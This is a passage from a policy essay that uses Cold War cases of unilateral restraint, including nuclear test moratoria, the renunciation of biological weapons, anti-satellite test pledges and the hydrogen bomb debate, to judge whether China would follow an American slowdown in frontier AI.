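Mikhail Gorbachev stopped all Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and invited the United States to do the same. The Reagan administration refused, and Time reported that it regarded the offer as "a mere propaganda ploy". A State Department spokesman said that a moratorium was not in the security interests of the United States or its allies, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Gorbachev Extends Nuclear Test Moratorium Till Jan. 1*. The White House argued that nuclear weapons would remain an important part of American deterrence.

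Gorbachev extended the Soviet moratorium on nuclear testing several times while the Americans kept testing. In a secret memorandum to the Communist Party's Central Committee, *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (Wilson Center, 1986), senior officials counted 23 American tests during the moratorium and warned that further restraint might harm Soviet security. They also valued the political gains, and proposed to protect them by resuming only after the first American test of 1987 and by testing no more often than before the moratorium. The United States tested in early February 1987, and the Soviet Union resumed later that month, after a pause of almost 19 months.

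Gorbachev's restraint also influenced the American public and Congress, which makes the episode weaker support for opponents of a slowdown. In July 1986 his government let American seismologists set up instruments less than 200 kilometres from its main test site, over strong opposition in the Politburo. Some of the scientists involved recall in *How physicist Evgeny Velikhov helped end the US-Soviet nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, 2025) that a congressman displayed the first seismogram on the floor of the House of Representatives that August. The House then voted 234 to 155 to stop funding tests above one kiloton. The Senate refused to agree, and refused again in 1987 and 1988.

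Gorbachev announced a second moratorium on nuclear tests in October 1991. This time Congress passed a law that halted American tests for nine months and required them to end by 30 September 1996 if other countries had stopped. President George H. W. Bush signed it reluctantly in October 1992, because its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill with money for his home state of Texas.

The United States then kept its halt even when other countries tested. President Bill Clinton had warned in July 1993 that he would prepare to test again if another country broke the moratorium, and China tested that October. Frank von Hippel, a physicist then working in the White House, urged the administration not to carry out the threat. *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* (von Hippel 2019) records eight Chinese and six French tests between October 1993 and the end of July 1996, while the United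 States, Russia and Britain did not test. By then all three had large arsenals and saw more value in stopping new countries from getting the bomb.

The United States eventually stopped nuclear testing too, but only seven years after the first Soviet moratorium began, and through political pressure that may not be possible in China. American voters, scientists and members of Congress could put pressure on a president who wanted to keep testing. China has no independent legislature that could cut AI funding in response to an American slowdown. The precedent better fits the reverse case, in which a Chinese slowdown strengthens those in Congress who want an American one.

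### The withdrawals of 1991

The fastest response to one country's restraint came at the end of the Cold War. On 27 September 1991, without waiting for a treaty, Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical ones from its surface ships and attack submarines. Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, in the speech where he also declared his second nuclear test moratorium. Von Hippel and colleagues credit the initiatives with eliminating almost all land-based battlefield nuclear weapons on both sides.

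Neither the American nor the Soviet government had any right to inspect what the other did. Each relied on the other's statements and its own intelligence, and American officials later accused Russia of not keeping all its promises. But both leaders wanted the weapons gone. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved that summer, so there was no longer a front line in Germany where they could be used, and an attempted coup in Moscow in August had raised fears about who controlled Soviet warheads.

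It is also debatable who went first. Bush was taking up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier, and in 1988 Gorbachev had promised to withdraw 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe without asking for anything in return. By then the two governments had learned to trust each other somewhat, so they could do in eight days what had been impossible in 1985.

### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* says the US programme had just reached fruition after 25 years, so the country was giving up weapons that worked. Nixon's official reasons included the weapons' unpredictability, and the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Over the next three years it destroyed its stocks, with American and foreign reporters watching, and turned some of the laboratories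 over to cancer research.

When the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, its leaders had already decided, sometime between 1969 and 1971, to build a secret programme much larger than their existing one, using the new techniques of genetic engineering. An ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat ran much of it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) lists 15 agents that the new programme turned into weapons, up from nine in the old one.

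Zilinskas finds that the Soviet programme had stagnated in the late 1960s, and that the military had considered closing it. He thinks Nixon's decision may have helped the Soviet officials who saw no need for such weapons, but Yefim Smirnov and Yuri Ovchinnikov defeated them. Smirnov, the general in charge, wanted to save his programme. Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, wanted money for Soviet biology, which was far behind the West's. He knew that the leadership would pay for weapons more readily than for medicines.

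Distrust helped supporters of the Soviet biological weapons programme, who could argue that the Americans had simply moved the work to universities and private companies. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that American research was continuing, so they had to continue theirs. When the Soviet health minister visited a former American weapons site in August 1972, he complained that the visit was superficial. American intelligence increased the distrust with a deception campaign that falsely implied the United States had a secret programme, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*.

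The Soviet deception lasted because the convention provided for no inspections. The final text also dropped a ban on research that had been in the British draft, as CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, notes. Western governments grew suspicious after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people, but they learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to the programme in 1992.

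Both sides of the AI debate can use this case. Soviet planners saw an advantage in having weapons that nobody else had prepared for, which is what opponents of a slowdown fear from China. Yet the programme's advocates won by claiming that the Americans were still racing, and convincing proof that the Americans had stopped might have made it harder for them to win. It is unclear which mattered more, because Russia still keeps the documents secret and the scientists Zilinskas interviewed lacked the clearance to know why their leaders decided as they did.

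### Anti-satellite missiles

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of trackable debris in orbit. The following April, Vice-President Kamala Harris promised that the United States would not conduct such destructive tests. Nearly 40 countries eventually made the same promise. In December 2022, 155 states supported it in the United Nations General Assembly, while Russia and China were among the nine that voted against.

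The US pledge not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles is easy to check because radar can track the debris. The United States gave up little by making it, since it had shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite, and it kept its missiles and its other ways of attacking satellites. Russia and China objected that the pledge left these capabilities in place, and preferred their own draft treaty against weapons in space.

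Neither Russia nor China carried out another destructive anti-satellite missile test in the two years after the United States pledged in 2022 not to conduct them. They might have held back anyway, because both had already proved that their missiles worked and both have satellites that debris could damage. American officials said in 2024 that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites, which the pledge does not cover. Many countries without anti-satellite missiles joined the pledge, but Russia and China, the two rivals the United States most wanted to influence, did not.

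### Two races against imaginary leads

Countries have also raced because they overestimated a rival. In 1939 Leo Szilard, Albert Einstein and other scientists feared that Germany would use the recent discovery of nuclear fission to build a bomb. The Quincy Institute's *Achieving a Safer U.S. Nuclear Posture* says they urged the American government to build one solely to deter Hitler.

The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, since German scientists had helped to discover fission and Germany had started a uranium project in the spring of 1939. But by the middle of 1942 the German army had decided that a bomb would come too late for the war, and the project stayed small. In late 1944, Allied investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The Manhattan Project, which by then employed more than 100,000 people, continued. Joseph Rotblat was the only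 scientist known to have left because the original reason for the work no longer applied.

Western secrecy about fission helped start the next nuclear race, with the Soviet Union. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on fission. He guessed that the research had become a secret weapons project and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Stalin also had spies in the Western project, so he did not depend on Flyorov's guess. A laboratory that stops publishing to prevent copying may still lead its rivals to suspect that it has found something.

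The missile gap of the late 1950s began with Khrushchev's boast that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American forecasters predicted that he would have hundreds within a few years. In September 1961, using satellite photographs, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles, and the true number was probably four. The United States still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary who oversaw this, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had known Soviet plans better.

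By 1967 the United States had stopped adding land-based missiles, at 1,054, but the Soviet Union passed that number and kept building. The American Spectator, a conservative magazine, cites Harold Brown, President Jimmy Carter's defence secretary, who admitted that American restraint had not persuaded the Soviets to do the same. This is a strong example for opponents of a slowdown, though American restraint was only partial. The United States put several warheads on individual missiles instead, and its total of long-range warheads more than doubled during the 1970s. Soviet planners had little reason to be reassured by a limit on missiles but not warheads. Similarly, a cap on training compute would not reassure a rival who thought progress came mainly from better methods.

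A mistaken view of a rival can still do damage. In late 2025 President Trump called for new nuclear tests because, he said, other countries were testing, a claim Cortright says was incorrect. President Vladimir Putin replied that Russia would test if the United States did.

### The argument over the hydrogen bomb

The debate closest to the present one took place, mostly in secret, between October 1949 and January 1950. The Soviet Union had just tested its first atomic bomb, years earlier than many Americans expected. Edward Teller and other physicists wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be a thousand times as powerful as an atomic bomb, though nobody yet knew how to make one work.

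The Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six of the eight members who wrote its report thought the United States should never build one. They recognised that the Soviet Union might do so anyway, but argued that American work would not deter it from trying. They also thought that if the Soviet Union succeeded and attacked, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs.

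Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, the other two, wanted the decision to depend partly on the rival. They proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because any country developing the weapon would eventually need to test it, and other countries would probably detect the test.

Supporters of the hydrogen bomb argued that the Soviet Union would not hold back and that the United States could not accept its enemy having a weapon it lacked. President Harry Truman heard his advisers' final recommendation in a meeting that lasted about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and his advisers said they could. On 31 January 1950, he ordered work to continue.

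Truman's advisers were right about Soviet intentions. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, joined a group working on it in 1948, before the American debate began. He wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on.

Waiting to develop the hydrogen bomb might not have endangered the United States. The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a much less powerful design in August 1953 and a comparable one in November 1955. In *The Advisors* (1976), Herbert York, the first director of one of the two American weapons laboratories, argued that the United States could have started after the 1953 Soviet test and still had its own bomb at about the same time as the Soviet Union had a comparable one. The United States also had more than 1,000 atomic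 bombs by 1953, so it would not have been defenceless in the meantime.

York had the benefit of hindsight, which Truman lacked. A Soviet breakthrough in 1951 would have made delaying the hydrogen bomb look foolish. York's argument also assumes that a leading country that waits can catch up quickly once it starts. Brose and Thiessen deny this for AI because, unlike a hydrogen bomb, an AI system can help design its successor.

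In 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had organised American science during the war, proposed something more like pacing. He wanted the United States to postpone its first hydrogen bomb test while it sought an agreement that nobody would test such a weapon. The country would have continued its research and held back only the test, the final and visible step. The government tested the bomb on schedule, so nobody knows how Stalin would have replied.

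### Comparing the cases

The table leaves out the two mistaken races, in which nobody held back.

| What the country gave up | Could others check? | Military value | Cost of waiting for a reply | What it kept | What the rival did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric tests, 1963 | Yes, from debris | Low, since underground tests continued | Low | Its whole arsenal | Agreed to a treaty within weeks |
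| All nuclear tests, 1985–87 | Largely, with seismometers | Moderate | Grew with each American test | Its whole arsenal | Kept testing, then stopped in 1992 |
| Battlefield nuclear weapons, 1991 | Partly | Low and falling | Low | Long-range nuclear weapons | Announced similar steps in eight days |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | They could see the destruction, but could not rule out secret work | Disputed | Low while nuclear deterrence held | Nuclear weapons | Signed a treaty and cheated |
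| Destructive anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | Yes, from debris | Low | Low | Its missiles and other methods | Refused to join |
| The hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 (proposed only) | Tests yes, research no | High | Disputed | Atomic bombs | Was already working on its own |

Rivals followed most readily when the concession was visible and the weapon was easy to spare. A weapon that one country can easily spare is often one that its rival can spare too. The table contains no case in which a rival followed a country in giving up a weapon that both considered decisive.

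Six cases are far too few to estimate a success rate, and they are not a random sample. Five mainly involve the United States and the Soviet Union, and two of the favourable outcomes depended on Gorbachev. People also remember famous speeches and scandals better than quiet decisions not to build something. The results can change as secrets come out. For example, a table drawn up in 1975 would probably have counted biological weapons as a success.

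### Where frontier AI falls

In military value, frontier AI resembles the hydrogen bomb more than anything countries have given up. Its usefulness to armies is uncertain, as the hydrogen bomb's was in 1949, but the American and Chinese governments both expect it to matter a great deal. Beijing is therefore less likely to copy an American slowdown merely out of goodwill. A slowdown may also make the country's own models safer even if nobody follows, a benefit that most of these concessions lacked.

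A country that slows down keeps its existing models, and the United States would also keep its nuclear weapons. But models lose their relative value faster than warheads do. A Soviet warhead from 1985 was just as destructive in 1987, no matter how many tests the Americans had carried out, whereas a two-year-old model may be of little use for finding software flaws before a rival's newest model finds them.

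Whether other countries can see that a slowdown rule is being followed depends on what it restricts. They can see a very large data centre from space, much as they could detect an atmospheric nuclear test, but the research inside it is harder to observe, like work in a biological laboratory. Without auditors Beijing trusted, Chinese officials could say that American companies had moved their best work out of sight, as Soviet officials said of American biologists.

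The biggest difference between AI and the cases in which restraint worked is how much a country could lose by waiting for its rival to respond. Gorbachev waited almost 19 months for an answer to his first moratorium and did not get the one he wanted. In that time, a country working at half its rival's pace would lose a six-month lead and fall behind. Osgood would have recommended a smaller first step. Two months at three-quarters of the rival's pace, for example, would shorten the lead by only half a month. But estimates of the gap between American and Chinese models differ by several months, so Beijing could not detect such a small change from the models themselves. It would need other evidence, such as audited records of how American companies had used their chips.
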